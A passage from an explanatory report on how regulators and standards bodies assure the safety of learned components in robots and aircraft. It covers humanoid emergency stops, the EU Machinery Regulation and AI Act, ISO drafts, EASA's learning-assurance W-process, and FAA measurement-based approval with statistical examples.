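The cosh function starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially, so the lean increases from about 5 degrees after half a second to about 27 degrees after a second. The robot hits the floor after about 1.4 seconds with some 620 joules of energy, roughly that of a 60-kilogram sack dropped from a metre. On a real robot the unpowered knees would probably fold, which would change how the robot falls but wouldn't prevent the fall.

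Cutting the power also enlarges the danger zone. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second travels 2.2 metres while it falls, and the fallen robot takes up 1.7 metres of floor. The monitor would have to act when the person was still almost 4 metres away, compared with about 1.1 metres for the arm in the earlier example. If the robot needs that much space, there is little advantage in running it without a fence.

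The EU Machinery Regulation leaves some room for a gentler stop. Normally, the machine must cut power to its motors once it has stopped. If operation requires the power to stay on, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and may trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid could therefore crouch first and switch off once it is low and stable.

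During the crouch, though, nearby people depend on the balance controller. The European Union's regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A balance controller that brings the robot down safely fits that definition. The regulation also requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation, so the maker must plan for a dead battery, perhaps with joint brakes or a reserve supply.

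Many developers now train robots to walk and balance using reinforcement learning in simulation. An assessor would once have left the trained network unexamined, but on such a robot it may be the component that has to work during an emergency.

### Standards still in draft

ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This definition covers two-legged and four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels, but not a robot with a human-like upper body on a broad, stable base. Prather similarly argues for classifying robots by what they can do and the risks they create instead of by their appearance.

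The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover homes, robots that a person steers continuously, or the handling of dangerous loads such as molten metal. A second part, on integrating these robots into a workplace, will follow.

Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication in mid-2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, the German standards body's entry for the parallel European project, gives a start date of January 2026. By June 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, at which members of the technical committee comment on it. It still has to become a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). A final vote with the same threshold follows.

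| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots | Published February 2025 |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Service robots, including personal care | Final approval, September 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft, June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Safety requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |
| ISO 26264-1 | Datasets for machine learning in humanoids | Working draft, April 2026 |

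Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports on a buyers' guide that examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published. Of the five, the dataset standard deals most directly with learning. ISO says it covers the quality, security and privacy of training, validation and test data for humanoids, whether they walk or roll. Good data will help developers, but an assessor can't use a data standard to determine whether a robot will stay upright when someone bumps into it.

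### The Machinery Regulation and "self-evolving" behaviour

Under European law, the maker of a machine must assess whether it meets the legal requirements, and most machines need no outside check. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, the Machinery Regulation makes an exception for six categories of product with a higher risk factor. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved for the task, must assess these products.

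Two of the six categories concern learning. The first covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The second covers machinery with such a system built in, where the notified body assesses that system, not the whole robot.

The built-in category matters most for legged robots. The regulation's definition of a safety component covers parts sold separately that the machine can work without, or that ordinary parts could replace. A humanoid can't walk without its balance controller, so the controller hardly fits that definition, but it can still count as a built-in system that ensures a safety function. The regulation does not mention balance controllers, so the last two rows below are an interpretation.

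| Learned component | What prevents the injury | Must a notified body assess the learned component? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that moves a fixed arm | A conventional scanner that stops the arm | No |
| Network that detects people and triggers the stop | The network | Yes, if it counts as self-evolving |
| Policy that balances a humanoid while it crouches | A conventional scanner and the policy | Probably, if it counts as self-evolving |
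| Policy that walks, with a written controller for the crouch | A conventional scanner and the written controller | Probably not |

A maker who keeps learning out of the safety function can therefore avoid an outside assessment of the learned component. The maker's own risk assessment must still consider what the policy might do, because the regulation requires that errors in any control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations.

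The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen model counts. Several provisions suggest the term means a machine that changes after sale. The maker must consider hazards from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve over its life, and must prevent changes to settings or rules during a "learning phase" that could create a hazard. A frozen model has no learning phase after it leaves the factory.

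The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), as adopted, supports arguments both for and against outside assessment of a frozen network. Its reasons for outside assessment include dependence on data and opacity, and a frozen network has both. It also exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and that has been "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first condition, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second, because no one programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense.

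Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the broad interpretation, in which the law covers behaviour that came from learning, whenever the learning took place. This includes policies trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. Intertek sells AI assurance and would gain business if regulators agreed, though its argument fits the stated purpose of the rule. The narrow interpretation fits the word "evolving" better, but it would let a maker rely on a frozen network to detect people without any outside assessment of that network, which would largely defeat the purpose of the category.

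The European Commission is preparing a guide that could settle the matter in practice, though it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' article *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering subjects such as seat belts, vibration and protection against tampering. In October, the editorial group had still not agreed on the text about AI-based safety functions. Makers had no official answer in early December, less than seven weeks before the regulation was due to apply.

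The regulation adds requirements for systems that do count as self-evolving and operate with some autonomy. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. These requirements are sensible but do not specify how reliable a learned safety function has to be or how to measure that reliability.

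### What the 2026 amendments to the AI Act changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. The maker of a robot with a learned safety component could therefore face two sets of requirements for the same part. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed most of this overlap. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, according to ERTICO, a mobility organisation.

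The amendments move machinery to the part of the AI Act's annex where the Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as data quality, technical documentation, quality management and monitoring after sale. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until European AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show compliance.

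The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for about a year and a half without its detailed AI requirements. The amendments, which also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for AI in products to August 2028, did not create all of this gap. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime and to take account of the state of science and technology. The most relevant standard for humanoids is still a draft.

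The amendments also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component in a way that directly affects separation. A system used only for non-safety purposes, such as automation or convenience, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that moves boxes behind an interlocked gate is automation, and the gate makes its failures largely harmless. If the same policy also keeps a humanoid upright beside a worker, its failure can injure someone. The classification therefore depends on how well the separation works, as well as on what the maker calls the component.

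Even then, the AI Act classes the system as high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment. Whether a robot needs one again depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". The unfinished chapter of the guide will therefore influence which learned systems must meet the requirements due in 2028.

### China's plan for humanoid standards

China has organised its standards around the humanoid as a product. In August 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed creating at least 100 key standards by 2028, which more than 200 companies would promote and apply. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists subjects including capability testing, key technologies, platforms, application scenarios and safety governance. The draft also calls for a system for grading humanoids' capabilities, unique identifiers for individual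 robots, and requirements for work in structured and semi-structured factories.

The draft defines humanoids as AI-driven machines with human-like forms and capabilities that can carry out complex tasks autonomously. The scope of ISO 25785-1, by contrast, depends on balance and does not mention learning. The topics in Xinhua's report do not settle how a maker should show that a learned balance controller is safe. Performance grades could mislead buyers about safety, since a robot that completes 99% of its deliveries may still fall on someone during the other 1%.

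The ministry has reasons to hurry. By July it had counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models, over half of the world total, and a programme begun in June aimed for the capacity to deploy 10,000 units by the end of the year. On 2 December it proposed writing nine mandatory standards, on subjects including electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design, and allowed only one week for comments. According to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), the ethical design standard would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot, ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact, and have a single control that turns off its emotional mode. The standards' technical limits are still to come.

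In the United States, Peggy Johnson, who runs the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has called for voluntary, industry-led standards instead of binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique points out that Agility has a commercial interest in shaping safety standards before regulators set them. Voluntary standards can be revised faster than regulation, but they bind only the companies that adopt them.

### Can designers keep the two apart?

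The best argument for separation is that a legged robot has to balance actively, but a written controller can do the balancing. Engineers made robots walk this way before they trained networks to do it. A developer could let the learned policy handle walking and work, and have a written controller take over when a scanner detects someone too close, lower the robot into a crouch and switch it off. The assessor would examine the scanner, the switch and the written controller, much as for the guarded policies described earlier.

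This design limits what the robot may do, because the monitor has to keep it out of any position from which the written controller can't make it crouch safely, such as halfway up a staircase with a heavy box. A maker may have to give up some of the fast, agile movement that made learning attractive. A robot with a broad wheeled base avoids most of the problem because it can stop and cut its power like an older machine, but it can't climb stairs.

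Critics of the older approach think the problem goes beyond balance. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues that robot safety frameworks were designed for deterministic systems in controlled environments. The point about environments is stronger than the one about determinism, because an interlocked gate works even with an unpredictable controller, as long as there is a fence and people in the workplace know to stay outside it.

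A robot sold for general use also lacks a fixed task. Risk assessment under the Machinery Regulation starts from the machine's intended use, and a self-evolving system must stay within its defined task. If a humanoid accepts any spoken instruction, the maker cannot list everything people will ask it to do. Restricting it to a list of approved tasks would make assessment possible but remove much of the reason for buying a general-purpose robot.

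Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, by about April 2028, slightly before ISO 25785-1 is due. Koetsier cites Erikk Cass of the company iMerit, who says that a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance has already made a mistake in an earlier decision. Robots still need collision avoidance, but Cass's point explains why a good stop is not enough in a home with children, pets and half-hidden objects, where such mistakes may be frequent.

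In some home tasks, stopping is dangerous. When a care robot is helping someone out of a chair, the person may fall if the robot freezes, crouches or lets go. The safest response may be to finish the lift or to lower the person slowly, and to choose between them the robot must judge the person's balance as well as its own. A developer who uses a learned policy for that judgement has put the policy inside the safety function and needs evidence about the policy itself.

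## Certify the training process

EASA, the European aviation regulator, and the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE look to the development process for evidence about a learned component itself. Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, but a developer can control and record the training data, how the training ran and the checks that followed.

### From checking code to checking learning

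The idea came from joint studies by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss AI start-up. The first defined a "learning assurance" framework, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. A second took ten months, and the aviation news service AIN (2021) reports that both contributed to guidance that EASA released for public comment in April 2021.

Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA as arguing that assurance should shift to the data and to "the learning and its verification". By September 2026, EASA was telling Asian and Pacific regulators that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it (EASA, 2026). EASA is right on this point, because two teams can train the same network with the same code and get different behaviour if one of them photographed people only in summer.

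Learning assurance extends development assurance to data, training and the trained model. EASA's full definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, covers both the training process and its result. Planned and systematic actions should give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning. The model must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (work about as well on new data as on the data used to build it) and be robust (keep working when its inputs are noisy or unusual).

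EASA set out the details in a concept paper in December 2021 and a longer one in March 2024. Neither is binding. EASA describes the 2024 paper as a first set of usable objectives and warns that the information in it does not guarantee approval. The agency can still apply the paper to a particular product through a certification review item, a document that settles an open question for one project.

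### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V for the learned part, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the committee's version, in which the first V ends with a verified trained model and the second takes that model through implementation to a test of the whole system. EASA instead places the learning V underneath the system V, but the steps are much the same.

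Take a delivery drone whose network examines camera images of a landing spot and reports whether anyone is standing there. The figures are invented.

The developer starts with requirements for the learned part. The usual safety assessment of the whole drone determines what the network has to achieve, such as reporting at least 99.5% of the people on the spot. That figure is meaningful only under stated conditions, such as daylight, dry weather and a height of 10 to 30 metres. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) names three definitions as central to learning assurance: a concept of operations, an operational domain, and an operational design domain for the learned part.

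The committee calls the learned part a machine learning constituent. Assessors treat it as a single unit, made up of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For the drone, the unit includes the few lines of code that crop each image before it reaches the network. A mistake in those lines could cut off a person at the edge of the picture even if every weight in the network were right.

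In the next step, data management, the developer has to show that the images cover the stated conditions. Suppose the developer distinguishes three bands of height, four kinds of light, five surfaces and four postures. That makes 240 combinations, and a set of 60,000 images contains an average of 250 for each. Some combinations could still have no images at all, such as a person lying on gravel under a low sun. The developer also has to define how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the data must be, and then check the data against those definitions. The developer splits the images into separate sets for training, for choosing between versions of the model, and for the final test.

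The developer documents every step from raw images to finished model, which restores some of the lost traceability. If the drone comes down beside someone holding an umbrella, an investigator can find out which version was flying, which images it was trained on and whether any contained umbrellas. If none did, the investigator has a plausible cause. If thousands did, the record helps little, because it shows how the model was made but doesn't link any weight to a requirement.

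Training takes place offline, before the drone flies. The developer must identify the hardware and software used for training, but has to qualify these tools only if it wants to use the reliability of the training as evidence. EASA would prefer developers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the frozen model it produces.

The developer then verifies the trained model on images that were not used to build it, compares the results with the 99.5% requirement, and tests how the model handles blurred or noisy images. Engineers and the authority also need some explanation of the model's behaviour, for example a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced an answer. If nobody can fully understand the model, EASA expects additional safety measures.

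Implementation moves the model from a powerful computer to the small processor on the drone. To save memory, the developer might store each weight in steps of 1/128, so that 0.137 becomes 0.141. Millions of these rounding errors can change the network's outputs. Objective LM-06 of EASA's concept papers requires the developer to document each such transformation and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. From this point, the established standards for software and hardware apply to the code and the chip.

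The last step is to check that the deployed model behaves like the trained one. Software reviewers can confirm that the code multiplies and adds correctly, and hardware reviewers can confirm that the chip works, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that checks on individual items cannot establish whether the deployed model is faithful to the trained one. The developer therefore has to compare the two models after integration. If the trained model detects 99.6% of the people in the test images and the deployed one detects 99.3%, the deployed model fails its requirement even though nobody made a coding error. If the developer later changes the processor, they have to do an impact analysis to determine which objectives to reassess.

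### The objective on generalisation bounds

Objective LM-04 goes further than good test results. It calls for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, meaning a mathematical limit on how much worse the network will do on new data than on the data it learned from. One of the simplest bounds in learning theory is:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent training examples, b is the number of bits needed to store the network's weights, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound loosens as b grows because a larger network has more ways to fit coincidences in its training data. It tightens as n grows because coincidences become rarer.

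If a small network has 13,000 weights, each stored in eight bits, and is trained on 10 million examples, then with δ at 1%, its error rate on new data will be at most 6 percentage points above its error rate in training. This guarantee is meaningful but far too coarse for the drone's 99.5%. For an image network with 10 million weights and a million training images, the same formula allows a gap of 527 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so this bound rules nothing out. Researchers have found much tighter bounds, but large networks are still a problem.

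EASA set its objectives before anyone had an established way to meet some of them. It then managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods. Airbus Protect (an Airbus subsidiary), LNE (the French national testing laboratory) and Numalis (which sells software for analysing neural networks) did the work. They tried their methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions, using the ACAS Xu networks.

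Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report mixed results on LM-04 in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary of May 2024. For moderately sized networks, some bounds were precise enough to give confidence that performance on the test data would generalise, but the bounds computed for deep networks were inconclusive. They also warn developers against misreading the theory, because some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. An applicant who used such a measure to choose between two models could pick the worse one.

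The findings about data matter more, because every such bound assumes that new data will resemble the old. The formula above treats the training images as a fair sample of what the drone will meet. If the images contain no umbrellas and the streets are full of them, the bound no longer applies, however small it is. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of those factors, and they call the information that all the methods produced "fuzzy". To measure completeness objectively, a developer would have to know the full range of situations the system will face, and with that knowledge would have little need for a network.

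Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. Suppose a person is lying on the landing spot in one of every 10,000 deliveries. A representative set of 60,000 images would contain about six such images, too few to learn from. The developer therefore has to add more, which improves coverage of the rare case but makes the set less representative of real deliveries. Galibert and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable and expect developers to document and justify the balance they choose.

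The negative findings deserve some weight because they come from a consortium hired to find workable methods, and one of its members sells a tool in the field. Galibert and colleagues still recommend that applicants add statistical tests, simulated scenarios and conformal prediction, which gives a range of answers for each output so that the range contains the right answer a chosen share of the time. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to meet LM-04 with a mixture of testing and theory. For a network that reads camera images, most of that mixture will be testing, which is weaker evidence than the word "bound" suggests.

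### Why reinforcement learning is left out

SAE International and EUROCAE presented Draft 7 of the committee's standard (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States) in August 2025. The draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems. It covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, for functions up to level C, and excludes information security and human factors. Developers still have to do the usual analysis of what happens when the function fails, and can't use the standard if that analysis assigns level A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE say these limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, and promise a second issue covering techniques such as reinforcement learning.

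EASA set the same limits for its first applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these limits to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. They add that a developer can't treat a network as less critical just because it is a small part of a larger system.

Limiting the first issue to supervised learning was more than caution about novelty. Several steps of the W depend on things that reinforcement learning does not provide:

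| Step | Supervised network that recognises people | Flying policy trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A detection rate for labelled images | An outcome for the whole flight, which the reward only approximates |
| Data management | A fixed set that an auditor can inspect | Experience that the policy generates as it trains, usually in a simulator |
| Verification | Compare each answer with the right one | Fly many simulated missions and judge the outcomes |
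| Generalisation | New images must resemble the test images | The real world must resemble the simulator |
| Deployed model against trained model | Compare answers on the same images | Small differences can add up over a flight |

The simulator and the reward replace the data set, so an auditor would have to examine both. If the simulator contains people in parks but none on rooftops, a policy rewarded for quick deliveries may learn to descend fast over roofs, and inspecting labelled images would not reveal why. A standard could set objectives for simulators and rewards, but the committee has to write them. MLEAP did not provide these objectives either, because its recommended development process is also designed for supervised training before deployment.

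A developer could get round the exclusion by training a second network to imitate the first. The second network would use supervised learning, with a fixed data set and a target answer for every example. But those answers would come from the first network, so the developer could complete every step of the W without anyone having checked the policy being imitated.

EASA's first two concept papers also limit how autonomous a robot can be, regardless of how it learns. EASA classifies AI applications by the role people play, on a scale separate from assurance levels A to E. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems may act automatically under human oversight. Level 3 systems, called "advanced automation", operate with little or no human intervention at the time. The papers cover only levels 1 and 2. A drone maker can use them if a pilot supervises each landing, but not if the drones land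 with nobody watching, even when the network is small, frozen and trained by supervised learning.

Some developers have responded by returning to rule-based systems. EASA observed in its second concept paper that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, which works from explicit logic, much as the British hubs' agents did. Learning still dominated the applications it received.

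### A standard that keeps moving

The committee had existed for five years when SAE Update (2024) reported in February 2024 that members were fine-tuning the draft for a ballot and had mapped its objectives to EASA's. The ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and brought in about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then ran its own consultation from August to mid-September, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and SAE International planned a second ballot for March 2026. The publication date slipped as this went on:

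| Date of the forecast | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Before July 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| August 2025 | June 2026 |
| Late October 2026 | 31 December 2026 |

The first of these dates comes from an older version of EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page, and the last from the version online in late October 2026, when ED-324 was still a draft. There was no sign of a published edition in early December. EUROCAE has also made the title more modest, changing it from a "process standard for development and certification approval" of products with AI to "considerations" for systems with machine learning.

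The total of 1,800 comments doesn't show how many were serious, and a committee that works by consensus has to answer them all. The members also started with a good deal of material, including their own 2021 statement of concerns, EASA's papers, and AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. The scope matters more than the months lost since 2025, because after seven years the committee has still not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

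Reinforcement learning is much further behind. EUROCAE lists a gap analysis for 30 June 2027, which will compare the technique with ED-324 but won't include guidance on how to comply. The equivalent document for machine learning in general appeared in April 2021, five years and eight months before the current target date for ED-324. At the same pace, a standard for reinforcement learning would arrive in early 2033. The second effort should go faster because the committee can build on the W and its vocabulary, but a developer who has a trained walking or flying policy today can't base plans on that standard.

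### EASA's rules and the question of approvals

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems must be incorporated into aviation rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, aimed at AI-based assistance and teaming between people and AI.

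*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to separate areas of aviation. Under EASA's terms of reference for the whole task, the rules that may change include those on drone traffic management and air taxis, and the companies affected include drone manufacturers.

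Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern about ED-324 was whether it would be ready in time to support this rulemaking. It was not ready when the proposal came out, so applicants had no finished industry standard for meeting the proposed requirements.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 applications, including operations at which the human user may not be present (EASA, 2026). This is EASA's most relevant document for autonomous robots because it addresses both of the exclusions that kept them out. It is still draft guidance, and the November 2025 proposal does not cover level 3. A drone maker could use the draft to prepare for talks with EASA, but not as a settled route to a certificate.

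It is harder to establish whether any learned system has completed the European process. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that EASA had already used its concept papers on applications from several manufacturers and suppliers, and that the first formal approvals were due by the end of 2025. When EASA summarised its work for the Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, it listed a roadmap, concept papers, a rule proposal and research, but named no approved system. It described AI as "already being explored" in assistance to aircrew, air traffic management and drone operations.

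The best-documented acceptance is the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on the company's advisory cruise-altitude network, which took the form of an approved issue paper, the FAA's counterpart to a certification review item. Much of what developers are offering in Europe is equally modest. Ryan reports that EASA picked ten finalists from 50 entries for a showcase of AI systems in September 2026. The finalists included three tools that do not move an aircraft by themselves: one helps crews compare options, one analyses safety reports and one assists certification engineers.

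### Whether a good process makes a good product

A developer can follow every step of the W and still produce a network that fails to detect people under umbrellas. Critics have long made this objection to process-based standards for ordinary software, and the FAA has raised it about ED-324 because it prefers evidence about the deployed model to evidence about its development.

The objection is stronger for learned models. An assessor who doubts the paperwork for an ordinary program can read the code, but reading a learned model's weights would not resolve the doubt.

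SAE International and EUROCAE reply that their standard doesn't rely on process alone. Requirements for performance and data quality come from the system level, and the level of assurance depends on what a failure would do to the aircraft. They call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". In their view, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. In this sense, the drone's network would count as correct at 99.5%, even though it misses one person in 200, so the rest of the drone has to be safe when that happens.

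If the model has to pass a measured threshold anyway, this reply narrows the dispute between the critics and the committee mainly to what the records of data and training add to the measurement.

Checks on the training process add a reason to believe the test score. Suppose a drone's developer takes images from video and divides them at random between training and testing. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so nearly every test image closely matches one in the training set. The network scores 99.8%, and running the test again gives the same score. An auditor can't detect the mistake by examining the finished model, but will find it in an afternoon by asking how the developer divided the images. An auditor can also find out by asking about the process whether a developer tried 200 versions on the final test set and submitted the one that happened to do best.

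Process evidence is therefore strongest when it protects a test from errors like these, and much weaker when it substitutes for a test that nobody can run, such as one covering every object a drone might land on. Aviation accepts a disciplined process for conventional software partly because software developed that way has flown for decades. Learning assurance has no comparable service record, and EASA is keeping learned components out of level A and B functions while it gathers one.

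## Judge the finished model by measurement

The FAA would rather examine the finished model than the records of how a developer trained it. This preference underlies its doubts about ED-324 and shapes its plan for approving AI. If a drone's network must detect 99.5% of the people on a landing spot, an assessor can show it new images and count the misses. Such a test can show within a few weeks whether a model meets a modest requirement, but for the most dangerous functions it would take more trials than anyone can run.

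### The FAA's argument

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects existing regulations to work for frozen models even though tracing fails, because the regulations require a system to perform its intended function and any failures to be tolerable, however the developer made it. A research advisory committee recommended in 2022 that the agency write a plan for AI. The FAA hired a chief adviser on machine learning that June, started writing in May 2023 and released the roadmap in August 2024 after two rounds of discussion with industry, according to slides from the FAA (2024).

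Under the plan, the applicant first treats the trained model as a mathematical function and shows that it does what the aircraft needs. Engineers then use the established standards to check the software and hardware that compute the function.

The adviser, Trung Pham, explained this split at an International Civil Aviation Organization workshop. Pham (2025) argues in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* that a component's requirements come from the system around it, whether the developer chooses a network or ordinary code. The check against those requirements should therefore not depend on that choice either. In Adams's interview *I'm Here to Learn*, Pham gave the example of a network that recognises airports so that pilots don't land at the wrong one. It might recognise one of Houston's airports better than the other. For Pham, the engineering question is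 whether the network's minimum performance is good enough for safety, as with any other component.

The argument suits learned policies well, because an assessor can observe a policy's behaviour without being able to read its weights.

### Six characteristics of a trained model

Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA has presented to industry. The FAA expects applicants to use these to write requirements for each system, and then to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. Suppose, for example, that a network predicts how far a warehouse carrier will travel before it stops, given its speed, its load and the slope of the floor.

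| Characteristic | What it means | Possible requirement for the carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the right answers in the data used to build the model | Within 5 cm on the recorded stops |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | A prediction for loads up to 500 kg; for a heavier load, a value no shorter than the longest recorded stop |
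| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | An average of 8 cm on new stops |
| Level of confidence | How sure the applicant can be of the output | 95% confidence that at least 99% of predictions are within 20 cm |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | At most 1 cm for each extra kilogram |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Recorded stops for every combination of speed, load and slope |

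These definitions count behaviour as unintended only outside the operational domain, which leaves a gap inside it, where robots most often need help. If a camera network overlooks a kneeling person on an ordinary warehouse floor, the miss is inside its domain and counts only as an error. It affects the measured error rate only if the test included kneeling people. The FAA is aware of the wider problem. Its roadmap calls innocuity, the assurance that anything extra in a system does no harm, the largest challenge for AI, and proposes research to catalogue trained models' strange behaviours.

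The last characteristic also differs from the rest because it concerns the data, not the finished model. To check it, an assessor has to see some of the development records that the FAA would like to rely on less. Pham told Adams that the data must be complete but "nobody knows how to assure that completeness requirement". The consortium that studied European learning assurance reached much the same conclusion, so assessors who measure the finished model still face the hardest question about its data.

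The list also contains no numbers. In their advice to the FAA, Agogino and colleagues did not specify how much evidence is enough for a function of a given criticality. An applicant has to settle that with the agency.

Precision also means little for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because there are no right answers to compare its outputs with. An assessor can still measure sensitivity, but most of the evidence has to come from counting how many whole runs end badly.

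### Learned and learning systems

The FAA applies all this only to learned AI, its name for frozen models. A frozen policy counts as learned AI even if the developer trained it with reinforcement learning. The developer may record data in service and use them to train a better model, but each new version has to go through safety assurance before it flies. According to *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023), a 2016 FAA report on adaptive systems set out the first useful terms for distinguishing learned systems from learning ones.

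The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify each version of a learning system, so the evidence has to cover how the system learns. Pham compared this with adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings in flight. Some fluctuate too badly to use, so engineers study the rule that makes the adjustments. Because learning AI never yields a finished model to measure, the FAA has to rely on the kind of process evidence it distrusts elsewhere. The roadmap suggests that such systems may need recurrent certification and predicts that they will remain a research topic for more than three years.

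### The cruise-level adviser

The FAA wanted to learn from real projects, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. Its best-known project is a Collins Aerospace network that replaces a slower conventional algorithm for suggesting cruising altitudes to a pilot. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the goal was to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

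Collins deliberately chose a level D function. The pilot decides whether to climb, so a bad suggestion would normally only waste fuel. This let the company and the regulator work out what new kinds of evidence a network needs without putting a flight at much risk.

The company began with a white paper in three parts:

- The design of the network and its intended use, including the conditions in which it would operate.
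- The training data and how engineers had collected and selected them, along with the training procedure, its tools and its settings.
- Test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year. They agreed on a means of compliance, which states how this evidence can satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA recorded it in an approved issue paper. The agreement covers several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

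This is an achievement, but it is weak support for judging models by measurement alone. A third of the white paper describes data and training, so even the FAA's pathfinder relied partly on process evidence. The agreement also settles how to show compliance but does not provide a record of safe service. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the network.

The function was also unusually easy to measure, since the engineers could presumably use the old algorithm to compute reference answers for as many flights as they liked. For a robot that learned to lift a patient, there is no older algorithm to check it against, and every real test takes time, equipment and a volunteer.

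### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose a robot's policy fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If an assessor sees n clean runs, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the p for which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

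p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Fifty clean runs, a respectable number for a research paper, still allow a failure rate of nearly 6%. A single failure makes the limit considerably worse:

| Runs | Highest plausible failure rate with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
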